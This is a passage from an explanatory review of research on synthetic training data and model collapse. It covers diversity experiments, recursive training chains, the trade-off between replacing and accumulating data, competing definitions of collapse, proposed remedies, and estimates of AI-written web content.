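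In the theory's terms, the database moved the cutoff k further down the tail but didn't remove it, because nearly 2,000 rare diseases lacked recorded symptoms and so remained absent from the training data. The test also limited the number of cases per disease, which made the gains easier to see because common diseases could not dominate the average.

### Does more variety improve average scores?

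Most other experiments report only averages. For *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data and Its Impact*, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) pre-trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on mixtures of real text and synthetic passages. To make the passages, they extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia and had language models write about samples of them. The pre-trained models generally did better on eight standard tests when the passages covered more topics, but too many passages about each topic could make the results worse. The best synthetic data came from prompts that varied both the style and the intended reader, and a fairly even balance of real and synthetic text worked better than a mostly synthetic mixture.

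The researchers also found that diversity correlated with the students' scores. They measured diversity by having a language model sort ten random passages at a time into groups. They then divided the number of groups by the number of passages per group and averaged the result over thousands of samples. A topic that makes up 0.1% of the data appears in only about 1% of these ten-passage samples, so rare topics barely affect the measure. The datasets also differed in more than diversity. GPT-4o's text was more varied than GPT-3.5's, and students trained on it scored higher, but it was probably clearer and more accurate too.

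*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* tests how the variety of sources in fine-tuning data affects a model. The researchers took questions from a public collection and fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on answers written by people, by one model or by four models. They then measured perplexity on answers that other people had written. Both Llama models predicted the human text better after training on answers from four models than on answers from one. After training on four sources, the smaller Llama model also predicted the text better than it had before fine-tuning.

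This benefit could come from using several sources or from learning from a different model, and the experiment can't separate the two. The single source was always a Llama 3.1 model, from the same family as the student, and in the main comparisons it was the student's original version. Most of the text in the four-source data came from unrelated models. Training the student on one unrelated source would distinguish the two explanations.

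Zhu, Lin and colleagues varied diversity more directly in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (June 2025). They built seven versions of a dataset of questions about long texts, replacing different numbers of questions with paraphrases of others. For a story-completion task, they varied the number of topics given to the generator. In their main test, student models trained on more varied synthetic data generally had lower error on real examples, but their error was always higher than that of models trained on real data.

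The generated stories were worse training data than the real ones, even when a larger proportion of their five-word sequences were distinct. As the generated stories became more diverse, their KL divergence from the real stories rose from 2.45 to 3.02, while for the questions it stayed at about 0.01. The choice of topics may explain this. The real stories are short and describe everyday events, whereas the generator's topics included war, betrayal and horror. These topics add variety but produce stories unlike those the student model is tested on.

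Zhu and colleagues also mixed real and synthetic data. With the dataset size fixed, replacing as little as 10% of the real examples with synthetic ones increased the error. When they instead added synthetic examples to about 2,200 real question-and-answer pairs, the error fell, though one model got worse again when about 80% of its data was synthetic. The theory predicts this difference between replacing and adding. It doesn't predict the result for the stories, where adding more and more synthetic examples to 2,000 real ones made the students worse. Unlike the theory's memorizing student, which can safely ignore irrelevant examples, a real student also learns their style and proportions.

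### Faster pre-training with rewritten text

The strongest evidence in favor of synthetic data comes from pre-training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of synthetic text: rewritten web pages, and textbook chapters that a model wrote from keywords or outlines. They scored the trained models by their average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on 14 kinds of English text and a set of Wikipedia articles.

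With larger datasets, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds original pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as original pages alone. Rewritten pages alone gave no such advantage, and textbook chapters alone were notably worse than web pages. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds did not. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller experiments.

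Part of the gain may come from cleaning, because the web pages were unfiltered and one of the rewriting prompts asked for clear, well-structured English. A developer who already filters web text carefully might see a smaller speed-up. But the results contradict the idea that adding any synthetic text must harm a model. Kang and colleagues estimate that most mixtures would reach a lower loss than web text alone if models and datasets could grow without limit, although this extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested.

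Rewritten pages keep their original subjects, so the difference between them and textbooks is what one would expect if missing variety matters. Text rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave student models no lower loss than text from the 8-billion-parameter version, and one style of rewriting gave a consistently higher loss.

The experiments don't show what happened to rare knowledge. Synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web pages, and loss rose when words that were frequent in the tests, including a Danish and a Turkish word, were rare or absent in a training set. Yet the web pages, which had the widest vocabulary and matched the test texts most closely, did not give the best average loss. A mixture can improve predictions of thousands of common words enough to lower the average loss even if it predicts a few rare words worse. Kang and colleagues didn't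 test for this by grouping facts or languages by rarity, and they note that their main measure is loss rather than task performance.

### Tasks that suffer less

How much a student loses depends strongly on the task. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) trained the same type of model on human data and on data from several open-weight generators. The ranges below cover the generators whose output was usable for each task.

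| Task and measure | Human data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment on a five-point scale, accuracy | 58.1% | 38.3% to 43.0% |
| Emotions in tweets, overlap with the correct labels | 59.0% | 26.4% to 40.8% |
| Parts of speech, accuracy | 93.0% | 71.9% to 82.2% |
| Grammatical links between words, accuracy | 93.2% | 8.5% to 24.9% |

These gaps have different causes. Unlike the human data, the synthetic tweets that the researchers examined most closely had no examples that stayed hard for the student throughout training. Some hard examples are unusual cases, but others may be mislabeled. For grammatical links, the generators often produced invalid structures that a program had to repair, so bad labels explain much of the failure, and more varied sentences would not fix it.

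*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) also reports that sensitivity to synthetic data varied strongly between tasks, in models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters trained on up to 50% synthetic data. Over repeated rounds of training, the models' calibration (how well their confidence matched their accuracy) worsened one or two rounds before their accuracy fell. The retailer's engineer could make a similar check after a single round by comparing the classifier's confidence with its accuracy on each of the 50 rare kinds of complaint. If the classifier is 95% confident on one kind but right only half the time, it needs more real examples of that kind.

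Mathematics with checkable answers is less exposed to some of these losses. A program can discard wrong answers before training, and the method that solves a common problem often solves a rare one too. That may be why small models improved after training on synthetic competition questions in the comparison of prompts described earlier. Training on common examples doesn't help with rare facts in the same way. A student model that has learned to add can add two numbers it has never seen together, but it can't work out which ferry serves Foula from examples about other companies.

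Even in mathematics, the protection depends on someone checking the answers and supplying varied questions. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a second network on the greatest common divisors that their first network had produced, including its mistakes. The second network failed to learn some divisors that a network trained on correct answers had learned. A checker would have caught those mistakes, but discarding the failed problems would remove mostly hard cases, so the developer would still have to put them back with the right answers.

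## What happens when models are trained on model output repeatedly

A student model trained on synthetic data may later generate the training data for another model, which inherits the student's gaps and adds some of its own. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., Nature, 2024; preprint 2023) made this the best-known worry about synthetic data. The paper divides model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, models begin to lose the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

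### Losing items by chance

Rare kinds of text can disappear even if the models make no errors. Suppose each generator perfectly copies the frequencies in its training data, then writes 10,000 complaints to train the next one. If one real complaint in 10,000 is about a ferry, the first dataset may contain none, and then no later generator can write one. If the first dataset contains one or two, there is a similar risk that the next will contain none.

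| Expected number in the first dataset | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 5 rounds | Gone after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | almost never |

Shumailov and colleagues proved that such a chain always ends with a single item repeated forever, and that each item's chance of being the one left equals its original share. Reaching that point takes a very long time with large datasets, but the rarest items disappear in the first few rounds.

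### The Gaussian example

The same paper analyzes a chain of bell curves. Suppose the retailer has 100 refund claims, with amounts drawn from a bell curve with a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $10.

1. A program estimates the mean and variance from the 100 claims. By chance, the mean is typically off by about $1 and the standard deviation by about $0.70.
2. The program draws 100 new claims from a bell curve with these estimates and discards the old ones.
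3. It estimates the mean and variance from the new claims alone, draws another 100, and so on.

Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. But a factor of 0.9 followed by one of 1.1 leaves 0.99, so repeated multiplication tends to shrink it. With M claims per round and a starting variance of σ₀², the typical variance after t rounds is about

σ₀² × exp(−t / (M − 1))

After 100 rounds, the typical standard deviation is $6. If the mean is still $50, the share of claims above $80 has fallen from about one in 740 to one in three million. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the decline is exponential and depends on the number of rounds divided by the sample size. With 10,000 claims per round, the same shrinkage would take about 10,000 rounds.

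The mean also wanders, because each round adds a new error. Its expected squared distance from the starting point is tσ₀²/M, which grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues' 2025 position paper points out that this wandering, not the vanishing tail, makes the expected distance from the original distribution grow to infinity in Shumailov and colleagues' theorem. That expected distance is an average over many possible chains, and a few chains that wander very far push it up. In almost every chain, the mean settles down as the variance approaches zero.

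### A language model trained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on real text from 115 to 34. For each block of 64 tokens in the training set, the tuned model then generated the next 64. The researchers trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process.

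When Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original text, performance fell "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or that it rose from 20 to 28. Schaeffer and colleagues report that perplexity in the same experiment rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation and trained for longer, performance fell only slightly.

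The text itself got much worse. Given a passage about the builders of medieval churches, the first model wrote about church architecture, with some errors. The fifth listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Later models wrote more of the sequences that were likely under the first model, but also some that it would never have written. These lengthened the tail of high-perplexity text, which consisted of errors rather than rare subjects.

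The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repeated training. The models generated their text with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation, so each generation's text was already less varied than what the model had learned.

### The error after n generations

Dohmatob and colleagues extended their error law for one generation to a chain. If each generator learns from T₀ examples written by the one before, and a memorizing student learns from T examples written by the nth, its error on real data is about

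T^(−c) + n × T₀^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/s

For s = 1.5 and a million examples at every stage, each power is 1%, so the error, ignoring constant factors, is 2% after one generation and 6% after five. Keeping the second term at 1% for five generations would take 125 million examples per generator.

If the generators copy frequencies perfectly, multiplying by n gives an upper limit, because the items at risk in later rounds are mostly the same rare ones, and each can be lost only once. In a chain like the one with the ferry complaints, at s = 1.5, the share of real cases missing after ten rounds is about 1.8 times the share missing after one.

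Sampling settings can greatly speed up the loss. If every generator runs at temperature τ and the next one learns its output distribution exactly, a Zipf exponent of s becomes s/τⁿ after n rounds. At τ = 0.9, an exponent of 1.5 rises to 4.3 after ten rounds, and the most common item's share rises from 38% to 94%. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that a low temperature in such a loop eventually concentrates nearly all the probability on one output.

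Dohmatob and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 repeatedly on its own continuations of Wikipedia text, with temperature and top-p both set to 0.9. The first generated dataset was still useful for training, but the second was much less so. Mixing in 2% original text at every stage greatly reduced the damage.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the chains described so far, each new dataset mostly or entirely replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web is usually added to the old text. They trained small language models from scratch on the TinyStories collection and used each one to generate a dataset of the same size. They then trained the next model either on that dataset alone or on that dataset and all the earlier data. The table shows the loss on test stories, where lower is better.

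| Model and temperature | First model | Fourth, data added | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, τ = 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, τ = 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 125 million parameters, τ = 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

Dataset size doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the old data but made each new dataset as large as the accumulated one, the fourth GPT-2 model's loss still rose to 2.18. The slight improvement with added data may come from longer training, since a larger dataset means more training steps. The experiment is also an easy test of whether rare content survives, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data had already lost much of the variety of human writing.

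Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the result with linear regression. If C is the first model's expected error, the nth model's is

data replaced: C × n

data added: C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.64 × C

If developers add each synthetic batch to the existing data, the ith batch is only 1/i of the training set when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. If they instead replace the data with ever larger synthetic datasets, the error terms sum to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. The theorem assumes that every round uses the same inputs and only the answers are synthetic, so it can't show whether rare inputs would be lost.

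### When accumulation provably works

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extended the analysis to models that generate the data themselves. They studied maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable, in a loop where each model adds M samples to all the earlier data. They proved that the distance between the latest parameters and the true ones is at most

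C × √(ln(4d/δ) / M)

where d is the number of parameters, δ is the chance that the limit fails, and C is a constant. The limit does not depend on the number of rounds, as long as M grows slightly with it, so it holds even as the share of real data approaches zero.

The proof requires that the model can represent the true distribution, that probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and that the data carry information about every parameter. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy such conditions, at least approximately. The last condition is doubtful for large networks, because many parameter settings can produce the same output. The proof also requires each model to sample from its full learned distribution, so that the errors in successive batches partly cancel. A low temperature or a top-p cutoff would push every batch in the same direction.

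Barzilai and Shamir also constructed a family of models that can collapse in the second round even when all the real data is kept. In their example, the real values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

1. A parameter α moves a little probability to values between 2 and 3, and makes part of the main block end slightly below 1. The largest real value falls just short of 1, so the best fit sets α to about 1/(2M) instead of 0. This first model is nearly perfect.
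2. The first model generates M values. About one time in five, at least one of them lies between 2 and 3.
3. The family also allows a spike in that region, which becomes extremely tall and narrow as α rises. Putting the spike on the stray value makes the combined data far more probable, so the second fit chooses a large α and ends up far from the real distribution.

This family depends on M, but a second construction collapses at any sample size, after a number of rounds that can grow arbitrarily slowly with M. Barzilai and Shamir call the examples artificial and attribute the collapse to the abrupt effect of small parameter changes. The examples still disprove the claim that keeping the real data always prevents collapse.

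### Eight definitions of model collapse

Some of the disagreement is about words. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions.

| Definition | What happens over the generations |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in error | Average error on real data rises quickly and severely |
| Any rise in error | Average error is higher than with real data alone |
| Diverging error | Average error grows without limit |
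| Collapsing variance | Output converges on almost identical items |
| Changed scaling law | Error no longer falls with more data as it does with real data |
| Lost or merged modes | Major groups in the data disappear or blend together |
| Lost tail | Rare items disappear |
| Invented data | Models produce items that could not occur in real data |

In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the levelling off showed that accumulating data avoids collapse.

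Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions unrealistically assume developers discard existing data after training a model. They expect developers to use more computing power and larger, better datasets, with synthetic text added to real text. Under those conditions, they don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit. They do expect models to lose rare items and some modes, though they can't say how many or how fast. To their knowledge, nobody had worked out how this accumulation affects model collapse under any definition not based on average error.

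Two of the four researchers also worked on Gerstgrasser and colleagues' paper, so they are partly defending their own result. Their description of web-scale pre-training is reasonable, but data replacement does happen on a smaller scale, for example when a retailer trains each year's generator only on the previous one's output.

They also calculate that the number of rounds before the chain of perfect copies collapses to a single item is proportional to the size of the dataset. With a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. But many items expected only once per dataset vanish in the first round, however large the dataset is.

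### A stable average with missing items

An experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues shows how a moderate average error can hide such losses. They trained a variational autoencoder on photographs of celebrities. This kind of network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them, and it generates a new face by starting from random numbers. When each round's generated faces replaced the old images, all the generated faces eventually looked the same. When the researchers added the generated faces to the old images instead, the error rose much more slowly and the faces still varied in gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

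The same network could still accurately rebuild a real photograph of someone wearing glasses or a hat. The test error depends largely on rebuilding real photographs, so it could stay fairly low even after glasses disappeared from the generated faces. The researchers judged this from sample images and did not count the glasses.

Rare items can also disappear when a developer trains on a fixed-size sample of a growing pool. Suppose 10,000 real complaints include ten about ferries, and nine generators each add 10,000 complaints that never mention ferries. A random sample of 10,000 from the combined 100,000 will contain one ferry complaint on average, and none about 35% of the time. A classifier that fails on every ferry complaint loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on real complaints. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this kind of sampling perhaps more realistic than training on the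 whole pool. They report, from the research behind *Collapse or Thrive*, that average loss appears to stabilize under it.

### Several models in the loop

Many models contribute text to the real web. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having more models reduces knowledge collapse. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and fine-tuned each copy on its share. In each of ten rounds, they pooled and shuffled the copies' output, then divided it among the copies as new training data.

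With OPT-125M, a single model had the lowest average perplexity on real text over the first three rounds, but a group of four did best over all ten. The group of 16 started badly and then improved. With the larger OPT-350M, the single model deteriorated more, and a group of 16 did best. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round mainly helped the single model and hardly changed the best number of models.

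It is less clear why using several models helps. Each of 16 models trains on only a sixteenth of the text, which is an advantage in itself once the text is poor. Hodel and West accept that this contributes, but their further tests suggest that it doesn't explain the whole effect. Their models differed mainly in which slice of Wikipedia they were trained on, whereas commercial models differ in more ways but share many of their most common answers. The study measured only perplexity, so it doesn't show whether several models preserve rare subjects that one would lose.

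### Small amounts of real data and other remedies

In 2026, Live Science reported that a single human-made data point can prevent collapse even if all the other data are synthetic. King's College London, where one of the researchers works, also publicized the result. The paper behind these reports, *Lost in Retraining* (2025), which Physical Review Letters published in May 2026, makes a narrower claim about exponential families, a class of fairly simple distributions that includes the bell curve. If a model from this class learns by maximum likelihood from its own output alone, it always collapses. It may be enough to add one outside data point, a prior belief about the parameters, or regularization, which penalizes extreme values.

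If the program keeps one real refund claim of $65 in every round, the fitted bell curve can't shrink to zero width around $50, because that would make the $65 claim impossible. However, this doesn't guarantee the right width. Similarly, one real complaint about a late parcel can't restore the complaints about ferries.

Another remedy is to generate more data each round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the growing error mainly to the new randomness in each round, which larger samples reduce. If the number of refund claims doubles every round, the total expected squared error of the mean stays below twice that of the first round. But after ten doublings, the dataset is 1,024 times its original size. Larger samples also don't correct the effects of a low temperature setting or a tendency learned in preference training.

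A third approach, truncated cross-entropy, reduces the influence of tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports on a study in npj Artificial Intelligence in which models using this method could be trained on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. *ForTIFAI* (2025), which describes the same method, appears to be the study's preprint. In the bell-curve version, the program learns only from samples far enough from the mean. Leaving out the 10% of samples closest to the mean raises the variance of the rest by about 11%, which can offset the shrinkage in each round.

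This method can preserve rare items that are still in the data but can't bring back missing ones. It may also give more weight to errors, since a sentence about imaginary jackrabbits is hard to predict too. Filters can work against any of these remedies. In Qiao and colleagues' simulations, a lopsided filter shrank the spread even though old data accumulated.

### How much of the web AI has written

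In a random sample of 10,000 webpages that the Pew Research Center collected in July 2026, one in ten showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them (Chavda, 2026, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*). *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the share is above a third among pages published since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The headline of Slashdot's *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* (2026) wrongly applies that figure to all webpages. Slashdot's summary also mentions 500,000 English-language pages and an AI detection tool, so the estimates depend on the tool's error rate.

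These figures fit accumulation better than replacement, since most pages in the sample showed no signs of AI writing. But a developer who collects only recent pages, for example to keep a model up to date, would get a much higher share of AI-written text. The share may also differ greatly in small languages.

Neither figure measures the share of AI-written pages in a curated training set. Developers remove duplicates, filter pages for quality, and add books, code and older copies of the web. A quality filter could lower the share by discarding AI-written spam, or raise it by keeping tidy AI prose and discarding clumsy human writing. Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the best mixture contained about 30% rewritten pages, three times the share of AI-written pages in Pew's sample. The effect on the tail depends on both the content and the number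 of synthetic pages.
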